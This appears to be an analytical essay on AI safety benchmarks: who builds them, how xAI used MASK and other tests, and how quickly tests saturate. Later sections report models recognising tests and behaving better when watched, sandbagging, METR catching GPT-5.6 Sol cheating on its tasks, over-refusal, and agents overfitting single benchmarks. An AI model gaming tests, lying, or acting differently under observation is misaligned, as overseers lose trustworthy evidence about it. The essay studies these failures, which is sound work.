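*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, presents 43,090 test items and a grading system that users can inspect and adjust for different purposes. The grades are as easy to read as a single score, and critics can see how the designers arrived at them. But MLCommons made the items from templates, which CAIS had warned against. It also withheld the names of the models it tested from its first report, which may have made the early results less contentious but meant that no company or researcher could gain a reputation by coming first.

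The simple score is still better for comparing methods against one well-defined failure. Every method is tested on the same prompts, and applying the same frequency and severity weights to every item would not change the ranking. A company deciding whether to release a product needs evidence that accounts for frequency and severity, because it has to weigh different harms against one another and consider what its users will actually do.

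## What the language-model companies publish and use

CAIS aimed its strategy at academics, who can build a career on beating a public score. Companies have other reasons to run a safety test. They can quote a good result to sell a model or delay a release because of a bad one, and they can keep either result private. A few companies now build most of the leading language models, so the value of a safety benchmark depends heavily on how they use it.

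### How industry came to lead the research

For decades, universities and companies divided AI research, with universities doing most of the basic research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), published in *Science*, described how companies were taking over basic research too. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* attributes the change to companies having more data, computing power and skilled people. Thompson told MIT Sloan that high costs were pricing academics out.

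*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that companies carried out almost all of the training runs that used the most computing power, and that research articles with a company's involvement received about twice as many citations as others. The gap in computing power is the stronger evidence of who sets the agenda. The citations are weak evidence, since companies may have hired people whose work was already well known.

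Companies also write many of the tests now. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 leading developers featured in their 2025 release announcements. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3 and 33.0 per cent, and for new benchmarks that Western developers featured, they were 64.5 and 27.9 per cent. These are counts of people, so benchmarks with more contributors affect the figures more.

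Developers had helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone featured ten that it had made itself. In DARPA's speech contests, a neutral referee chose the test and scored the results, and much of the method's credibility came from the referee's independence.

### What companies advertise

Academic papers used to establish which system was best at a task. Baack and colleagues argue that company blogs and press releases have largely taken over that role, for researchers as well as the public. Their collection covers 139 releases from 11 developers, four of which are Chinese and one of which, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit. Of those releases, 112 featured at least one benchmark, and the collection contains 231 benchmarks.

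Some developers release far more models than others, so a plain count of mentions would favour the tests those developers happen to like. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked the benchmarks by

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases).

Suppose one developer features a benchmark in 16 announcements, while four developers feature another in 9 announcements in total. The first scores √(1 × 16), or 4, and the second scores √(4 × 9), or 6, so the benchmark that more developers feature ranks higher.

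AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, was the most common benchmark and appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5 per cent. Thirteen of the top fifteen test mathematics, programming, or general knowledge and reasoning. MMLU and MATH still ranked tenth and eleventh, although they were by then four or five years old. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) were used by only one developer each, and 89 appeared in only one release.

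This result is compatible with the growing concentration that Koch and colleagues found in academic papers up to 2020. In both cases a few tests get a great deal of attention, but the company announcements also include many tests that hardly any other company reports. Those tests cannot start the kind of competition that CAIS wanted, because no rival has published a score to beat.

Developers disagree about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench is the third most popular benchmark. Its creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the use of software tools, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

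Baack and colleagues report that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety. For example, none tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. But they deliberately left out system cards, the documents on a model's tests and risks where developers usually report such results. The finding also depends on what counts as safety. SimpleQA, which tests whether models answer factual questions correctly, ranked eighth, and Stanford's AI institute counts it as a test of responsible AI.

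The study therefore shows what companies advertise, not everything they test. The result is still discouraging, because Duan hoped that a good safety score would become part of what impresses people about a model, and in 2025 the companies did not present their models that way.

### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA Diamond ranked second overall and first among Western developers, although its makers wrote the questions for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Specialists can answer its chemistry, physics and biology questions, but other people struggle to, even with the internet.

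Scoring a model's capability on GPQA takes only the questions and the answer key, whereas a supervision experiment also needs human supervisors. GPQA was easy to run and hard when it came out, so it suited developers who needed something more difficult than MMLU. Its adoption is a good example of the convenience that CAIS recommended, but it was convenient for measuring capability, not for the supervision experiments that served safety.

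Baack and colleagues suggest that a high GPQA score implies a model has outgrown human oversight. This goes too far, since the score measures only the model. Still, the incentive is awkward because developers earn publicity for a model that answers questions most people cannot check, but much less for helping people check the answers.

Humanity's Last Exam, which Hendrycks's group helped to make, consists of closed questions at the edge of expert knowledge, 41 per cent of them in mathematics, and never had a safety task of that kind. Its makers wanted questions that a model could not answer by a simple search, and described it as the last closed-ended academic test with such broad coverage. In 2025 it was the ninth-ranked benchmark across all the developers' models and the sixth across those with private parameters.

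The exam could help safety indirectly by showing governments and the public how quickly models are approaching expert knowledge. Its makers warned that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research independently. But the companies mainly used it to make their models look impressive. xAI's safety frameworks name several public benchmarks, but xAI did not make any safeguard depend on this one.

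In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the answers to 29 per cent of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Chemistry and biology make up about 18 per cent of the exam. If the same share holds for questions with pictures, the disputed answers make up about 5 per cent of the whole exam. That is a serious fault in a test of expert knowledge, particularly when good models' scores differ by only a few points.

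More than 60 per cent of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after this review. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly half the year remained and mentions of a new test usually grow for a while. Developers clearly did not abandon the exam, but nobody knows how many mentions it would have had without the criticism.

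### What the system cards add

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the institute's annual report, compares the benchmark results developers reported for seven prominent models. One table covers capability benchmarks and another nine tests of responsible AI, including HarmBench, Cybench, WMDP and SimpleQA. Most of the second table is empty. According to Stanford HAI, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the nine, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

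The statement about Claude is wrong, because Grok 4.1 is also in the table and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results on three of the nine benchmarks. These are WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a code word. The card also covers several safety tests that are not on Stanford's list. A developer could run a dozen respectable tests like these and still have no results in the table.

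The card compares two versions of Grok 4.1 with the earlier Grok 4. The "Thinking" version reasons before it answers, and the "Non-Thinking" version answers directly. In every row below, a lower figure is better for safety.

| Test | What the figure measures (%) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | questions on which the model lies under pressure | 43 | 49 | 46 |
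| Sycophancy | cases in which the model follows a user's misleading suggestion | 7 | 19 | 23 |
| AgentDojo | prompt-injection attacks that succeed | not given | 5 | 1 |
| AgentHarm | malicious tasks with which the model helps | not given | 14 | 4 |
| Cybench | hacking puzzles solved | 43 | 39 | not given |
| BioLP-bench | success at correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols | 47 | 37 | not given |
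| WMDP, biology | questions answered correctly | 87 | 87 | not given |

xAI ran the biology tests with its safeguards switched off and found that Grok matched or beat the human comparison groups on questions about knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the biology part of WMDP, the human figure was 61 per cent. xAI says that it responded by adding filters for restricted biological and chemical requests. WMDP's makers had hoped that developers would remove such knowledge from their models, but xAI used the benchmark as a warning and filtered requests instead.

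Later cards cover more topics. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use and loss of control, with separate sections on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published in August 2026 under its new name, also has sections on child safety and self-harm. More tests make models easier for outsiders to compare only if several companies run the same ones. Stanford HAI says that developers across the field do a good deal of internal testing but rarely report results on common benchmarks.

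Developers have also become less open about other subjects. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release, so the fall does not show that they published fewer safety tests.

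### Cybench and AgentDojo

In August 2025, xAI named four public benchmarks for measuring dangerous abilities in its *Risk Management Framework*, the policy that describes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release (xAI, 2025). They included the SafeBench winners Cybench and BioLP-bench.

xAI did not specify in its policy what it would do at any particular Cybench score. For cyberattacks, the company relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests. It justified this by citing private assessments by outside testers, in which its models had to find many security flaws and exploit them in sequence. The models performed below the level of a human professional. Cybench may have informed the decision, but it was not the stated reason.

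Cybench would in any case be a poor basis for a precise limit because it has only 40 puzzles. The four-point difference between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 comes to fewer than two of them. If the puzzles were a random sample of their kind, a score near 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. CAIS had recommended a few thousand items for this reason. However, realistic hacking puzzles take much more work to write than multiple-choice questions, and a small set can still show large improvements in models.

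By June 2026 xAI had changed its view of the danger, writing in a new framework that models working as agents could already give attackers meaningful help (xAI, 2026). The company described using filters, monitoring of the models in use, and training against requests for cyberattacks. The framework no longer names Cybench, and xAI does not attribute the change to any benchmark score.

AgentDojo tests whether an agent can do ordinary tasks while resisting prompt injection, so a company that reduces the attack success rate has made its product safer. Customers who give an agent access to their accounts have a reason to want that protection, so commercial interest should help this benchmark if it can help any safety benchmark.

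xAI credits its safety training for Grok 4.1's low rates of 5 and 1 per cent, but the card gives no result for a version without that training, so readers cannot tell how much it helped. The card also omits the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. An agent that can do almost nothing will resist most attacks, a problem that Jiminy Cricket also had. Grok 4.1 is presumably much more capable than that, but the completion rate would have shown whether it is.

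xAI measured the problem with AgentDojo, worked on reducing it, and published the result in the model card. However, the August framework does not include AgentDojo among its benchmarks, and xAI did not commit to holding back a release if the result was bad.

### MASK and xAI's release limit

MASK had a stronger role. Ren and colleagues made it because the field had no large public test of whether models lie. It has 1,000 public questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and records what it says. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers.

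xAI computes the dishonesty rate as

P(lie) = questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it / all questions.

The honesty score is one minus this rate. Suppose a model contradicts its beliefs on 450 of the 1,000 questions, states them truthfully on 250, and either evades the question or has no consistent belief on the other 300. Its dishonesty rate is 45 per cent and its honesty score is 55 per cent, although it answered truthfully only 25 per cent of the time. If the developer then trained it to evade 200 of the 450 questions it lied on, the dishonesty rate would fall to 25 per cent without the model making any more true statements. Evasion is usually better than lying, but a user who needs an answer would see less improvement than the score suggests.

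Ren and colleagues also supplied two methods for others to improve on, neither of which eliminated lying. Instructing a model to be honest improved honesty by about 12 per cent, and altering its internal activity to favour honesty improved it by about 14 per cent in some cases.

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework that left its limits to be set in a later version. For a test of practical virology, for instance, it gave the limit as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example, and listed a reference score of 22.1 per cent for expert virologists. MASK, a safety benchmark from CAIS, gained about as much influence as its makers could have hoped for when the August framework made a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on it a criterion for releasing a model.

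The limit was very lenient, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by only one point, with a rate of 49 per cent. If one treats the questions as a sample of all the situations in which a model might lie, that rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the model's true rate could be on either side of the limit. The six-point rise from Grok 4 is larger than chance would usually produce.

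xAI says that it trains its models to be honest and tells them in a standing instruction not to deceive users, which resembles the simpler of the two methods in the MASK paper. It reports that the training makes Grok 4.1 lie less. That may be true compared with an untrained version of the same model, but the new model still lied more often than the old one. Its sycophancy rate more than doubled too. MASK seems to have led xAI to measure the problem and do some work on it. The published figures do not show that the problem became smaller.

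A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, complains that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned model. The post is largely right about this limit, because a model that lies under pressure is a different danger from one that secretly pursues its own goals, and a rate of 49 per cent is little evidence of the second. Honest reporting would still help anyone trying to supervise a powerful system, so MASK measures something relevant, though nowhere near sufficient. xAI conceded that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

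The post also reports that xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, and defended this in the model's card. The framework's limit had no exception for programming tools, although honesty under social pressure arguably matters less in them than in general assistants. Making an exception after seeing the score treats the limit as a guideline rather than a condition for release.

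Hendrycks may also have influenced xAI's choice of benchmarks, since the company named him as a safety adviser when it launched in 2023. He helped to write MASK, WMDP and the virology test, and the other two public benchmarks that the August framework named for dangerous abilities had won prizes in a competition he judged. This does not prove that he chose them, and they may well have been the best tests available. But xAI is a weak example of a company adopting a benchmark on its merits, because personal influence could have led it to adopt a less carefully designed test too.

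xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit in the version of December, which it wrote to comply with California's law on advanced AI. The version of June 2026 dropped it. That document takes its main risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It bases the decision to release a model on whether the company judges the remaining risks acceptable, in the light of all the evidence and how reliable the tests are. It mentions public benchmarks only in general terms and no longer gives a numerical limit on dishonesty.

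A sensible argument for this change is that no single score can settle whether a model is safe. But the change also removes a promise that outsiders could check. Under the old rule, anyone with access to a Grok model could download the questions, measure its dishonesty rate and compare it with the one-in-two threshold, whereas nobody outside the company can repeat an overall judgement.

SpaceXAI still reports on a version of the benchmark, called "MASK-Rectified", in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the card for Grok 4.6. It corrected the MASK results for Grok 4.6 on 17 August 2026. Changing a flawed test can improve it, but scores on the altered version can be compared with the 2025 figures only if somebody runs both versions on the same models. CAIS advises leaving a benchmark unchanged, but it cannot make others follow that advice once the benchmark is public.

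### Tests that companies run in private

This may overstate the importance of public benchmarks, because other kinds of testing have grown. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. A common element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must introduce new protections. A company can check whether a model has reached a threshold with whatever tests it considers best, even if its competitors don't use them.

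xAI's framework of June 2026 lists many methods besides benchmarks. They include expert attacks on the model, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something dangerous. The company also planned to use substitutes for classified material and to train models to misbehave on purpose so that it could study them. For its biological safeguards, it had already worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with the research institute RAND. A thorough programme of this kind would reveal more about a model's dangers than a score on WMDP.

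Private tests can contain questions too dangerous to publish, such as those WMDP's makers withheld. No developer can accidentally train on another organisation's secret test, and the testers can change the questions whenever a new danger appears. A benchmark that is frozen and published, as CAIS advises, loses all three advantages but allows comparable scores and wide participation.

Outsiders cannot easily find the mistakes in a private test. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that its earlier cards had reported refusal rates for English prompts only, because it had failed to run the test's prompts in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI deserves credit for admitting the error. If the test had been public, another group could have run it in all six languages and noticed that its results did not match xAI's.

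According to the same card, xAI's filter missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20 per cent when the tester added a prompt-injection attack. For chemistry, the attack raised the rate from zero to 12 per cent. The framework of August 2025 required the system to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on an internal test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. The filter figures do not show whether Grok 4.1 met that condition, because the model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, and only xAI could work out the combined rate.

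Publication was also voluntary in practice in 2025. xAI released its leading model, Grok 4, that July without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published one on 20 August, more than a month later. xAI may have tested the model carefully before releasing it, but people who used it in the meantime had no published results to judge it by.

Independent organisations can fill part of the gap by running public tests. Stanford HAI reports that, in ordinary use, several leading models earned a rating of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, the successor to the MLCommons safety benchmark. When testers added jailbreaks, every model they tested became less safe. These results give buyers a comparison that the companies' own cards do not. However, the best-known independent evaluators, such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the voting site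 Arena, concentrate on reasoning, programming and mathematics. Stanford HAI attributes this partly to the difficulty of scoring properties such as fairness, which mean different things in a hiring tool and a hospital.

When a company is making a decision about one release, private tests and outside experts are probably more useful than any public benchmark. But private tests can't attract researchers the way CAIS wanted. A student who invents a better defence against prompt injection can demonstrate it on AgentDojo and publish the result, but can't try it on xAI's private collection of attacks.

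## Short-lived tests, models that recognise them, and automated researchers

When ImageNet-C and the softmax baseline became popular, their makers could take for granted that the tests would stay difficult for years, that an image classifier could not recognise that it was being tested, and that the researchers trying to raise the scores were human. By 2026, the makers of a language-model benchmark could not safely assume any of these things.

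### How long a test stays hard

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2018, and Meta was still reporting results on it in 2025. Hardt notes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that ImageNet itself supported nearly a decade of model improvements despite fierce competition. A researcher who found such a test late could still recruit students, develop a method and publish it while the scores mattered.

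FrontierMath Tier 4 had a much shorter life. It is the hardest part of a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems when the tier came out in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). QbitAI reports that in September 2026, 14 months after the tier's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

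The corrections make the first and last scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) fixed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If those 19 were impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old version was 62 per cent, so part of the jump from 38 to 97.6 may come from the corrections. But even if all the best model's correct answers in July 2025 were to the 31 sound problems, it had solved no more than about a tenth of them.

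Leaked answers probably don't explain the earlier progress. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld.

A test that lasts fourteen months, as Tier 4 did, leaves little time for academic research. If a doctoral student started work on the day the test appeared, spent six months on a method and waited another six for a conference to review and present it, other researchers would have two months to improve on the result.

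Mathematics is an extreme case, but many other tests have also saturated soon after release. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found that 29 were highly or very highly saturated by its measure, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The share was 54.5 per cent for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 per cent for those less than two years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A new benchmark may therefore already be saturated, although some old ones still separate good models from better ones.

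Developers respond by moving to harder tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a subset of MATH, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent when a benchmark is released. CAIS had also advised that scores start low, but hard questions are expensive because, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, very few people can write and check questions at the edge of a subject. Using models as judges saves a limited amount of this work. Hardt writes that when a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers.

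Epoch worked around the shortage of experts by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) presented 68 open conjectures for models to prove or disprove. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. Unsolved problems can be used as a test because a program called Lean can check a proof even if no human knows the answer beforehand. Safety researchers have no equivalent program for checking whether a model is honest.

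### Do safety tests age as quickly?

ETHICS and TruthfulQA will probably become easy at about the same rate as tests of knowledge, because scores on both rose closely with general ability in the 2024 correlation study. Progress on safety tests that don't follow general ability depends largely on whether a developer works on the problem. By 2025, GPT-5 had almost reached the top score on HarmBench, while Grok-4 was still far below it. On MASK, Grok 4.1 did worse than the model before it.

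A safety benchmark can therefore stay hard for longer than a mathematics test, which gives researchers more time to work on it, but it may stay hard because companies have made little progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that the task is solved. Safety benchmarks exist to get the task solved, so saturating quickly is a defect only if models pass the test while the problem remains.

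Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* for revising tests continually, and criticise the habit of producing static benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months. They give the example of car safety, where regulators first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its passengers, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. The CAIS advice to leave a benchmark unchanged so that results can be compared over five years still makes sense for a slow-moving problem like lying, but it has little benefit for a test that lasts 14 months.

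### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A language model may respond differently to a test because the wording of a request can suggest that somebody invented it. An image classifier, by contrast, handles a photograph of a dog the same way whether it comes from a benchmark or a phone.

Researchers can look for test recognition by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from about 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results come from different models and tests,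 so the higher figures do not show that Claude was more likely to suspect a test. Such counts also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five either-or questions about each one. A transcript's score was the fraction of answers that were "test". The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

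Part of that success could come from the collection's makeup, because ordinary chats are more common among the test transcripts and agent tasks are more common among the real ones. A rule that called every chat a test and every agent task real would have an AUROC of about 0.60. The models did much better, so they were also using other signs.

*EvalDetectBench* also found faults in the usual way of measuring awareness. Every judge model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the writer accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also affected the results. GPT-5.4 almost always said that the tasks in two realistic work benchmarks had a practical purpose. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually identified them as tests.

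Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think of it unprompted and act on it, and they assume that the models answered honestly. But they cite several studies, including Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested and saw safety-related behaviour change. This is good evidence that recognition can affect test results.

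### Why tests of conduct suffer most

If a model answers WMDP's questions correctly, it has the knowledge, whether or not it recognises the test. It could hide its knowledge by answering wrongly on purpose (sandbagging), so a low score is less trustworthy than a high one. On a test of propensity, however, a model can get an excellent score even if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

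Suppose that a model recognises a share r of the items in a test of honesty. It lies on a share a of the items it recognises and a share b of the others. The test then reports

measured lie rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose a model lies on 10 per cent of the test items it recognises as tests and 40 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises a fifth of the items, its measured rate of lying is 34 per cent. If further training teaches it to recognise four-fifths of them, the measured rate falls to 16 per cent. The developer sees the rate fall by more than half, although the model still lies just as often when it does not suspect a test.

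A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, since the model may misbehave because it recognises that its actions are simulated and have no real consequences. These errors are hard to correct because nobody knows in advance whether a particular test overstates or understates a model's safety.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that only three of 40 core benchmarks evaluate agents' lasting tendencies, while 16 mainly judge individual actions. Yet companies and governments partly rely on evaluations for important decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

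A fixed, public benchmark seems especially exposed, because its questions can end up in later models' training data. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety score also report how easily models recognise the test. This would help readers judge the score, but it would not show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

### What counts as solving a task

Tests of ability have a different weakness when a model can tamper with the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model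 it had tested with the same set-up.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

The first method assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks without cheating, and the second assumes that finding a loophole is as good as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

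METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less cheating, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A benchmark of cheating would have the same problem as the honesty test, since a falling score could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

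### Giving the benchmarks to machines

CAIS wanted benchmarks to attract academics. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported experiments that gave safety benchmarks to AI agents instead of academics, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Anthropic had already published similar experiments, including *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) in March, which described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, prompt injection and power-seeking, and compared the agents with human researchers.

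For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these agents proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received the model's scores. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum. They were told which benchmarks to improve on but never saw the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate monitor read each method's code before it ran.

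The targets included MASK, HarmBench and MACHIAVELLI, all of which Hendrycks helped to make, and MMLU was one of three checks on general ability. These old safety tests were still hard enough to be useful, but partly because Chen and colleagues chose models of two to seven billion parameters that had room to improve. With larger models, the agents might have had little to improve on some of the same tests.

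The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 40 to 70 per cent closes half of its gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which gives a single number while preventing good results from hiding a bad one. For shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.064, or 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its total is zero.

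Anthropic reports that the agents improved the scores for all ten failures and closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on each of the seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

That comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours for each proposal and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the top method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

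Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85 per cent on deception with 20 per cent for humans. But the agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the human figure is the average of all six proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human one, a much smaller difference. Both of these methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

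### Whether the gains carried over

For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation and tries over several turns to provoke another into misbehaving. This is better evidence than most safety benchmarks provide, because Chen and colleagues did not use the Petri results to choose the methods.

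However, these checks covered only the failure the agents were already working on. The main experiments did not test, for instance, whether reducing deception made a model more biased. Chen and colleagues looked at such side effects in separate week-long runs on two larger models, where Petri scored ten kinds of harm together. Both models improved on all ten, so reducing one harm did not require increasing another.

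Instead, the models became less helpful. On the smaller of the two models, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability did not flag these drops because it used only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "preserving general capability". The version with the more cautious title says "largely preserving", which is more accurate.

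### Is a good metric now worth more?

There is a strong case that benchmarks can steer automated researchers more easily than academics. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single proposal. Academics may neglect a benchmark, as they did SafeLife, but a company can assign agents to it whether or not the subject is fashionable or good for a career. The features that CAIS recommended for the convenience of academics, such as quick tests and automatic scoring, suit agents even better.

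The work may also apply directly to the leading models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released model had closed 72 per cent. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that supplied the score, and the usual alignment training must address many problems that the audit does not cover.

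*Alignment is not solved* argues more broadly for automation. Even if machines remain poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, they could try many, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. They could also relieve people of the engineering.

But agents exploit a bad metric just as quickly. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 per cent). Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark did no better on tests they had not seen. A larger prize for raising one score would only have produced more of this exploitation, as Goodhart's law predicts.

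Even with several benchmarks, the later part of the competition may have achieved little. Benchmark scores kept rising after the Petri audit had stopped showing much improvement. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit, on a ten-point scale where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4 and the winning method to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The results for prompt injection were similar. Chen and colleagues tested only these two failures this way, and they suggest that small models and short training may have limited the improvement.

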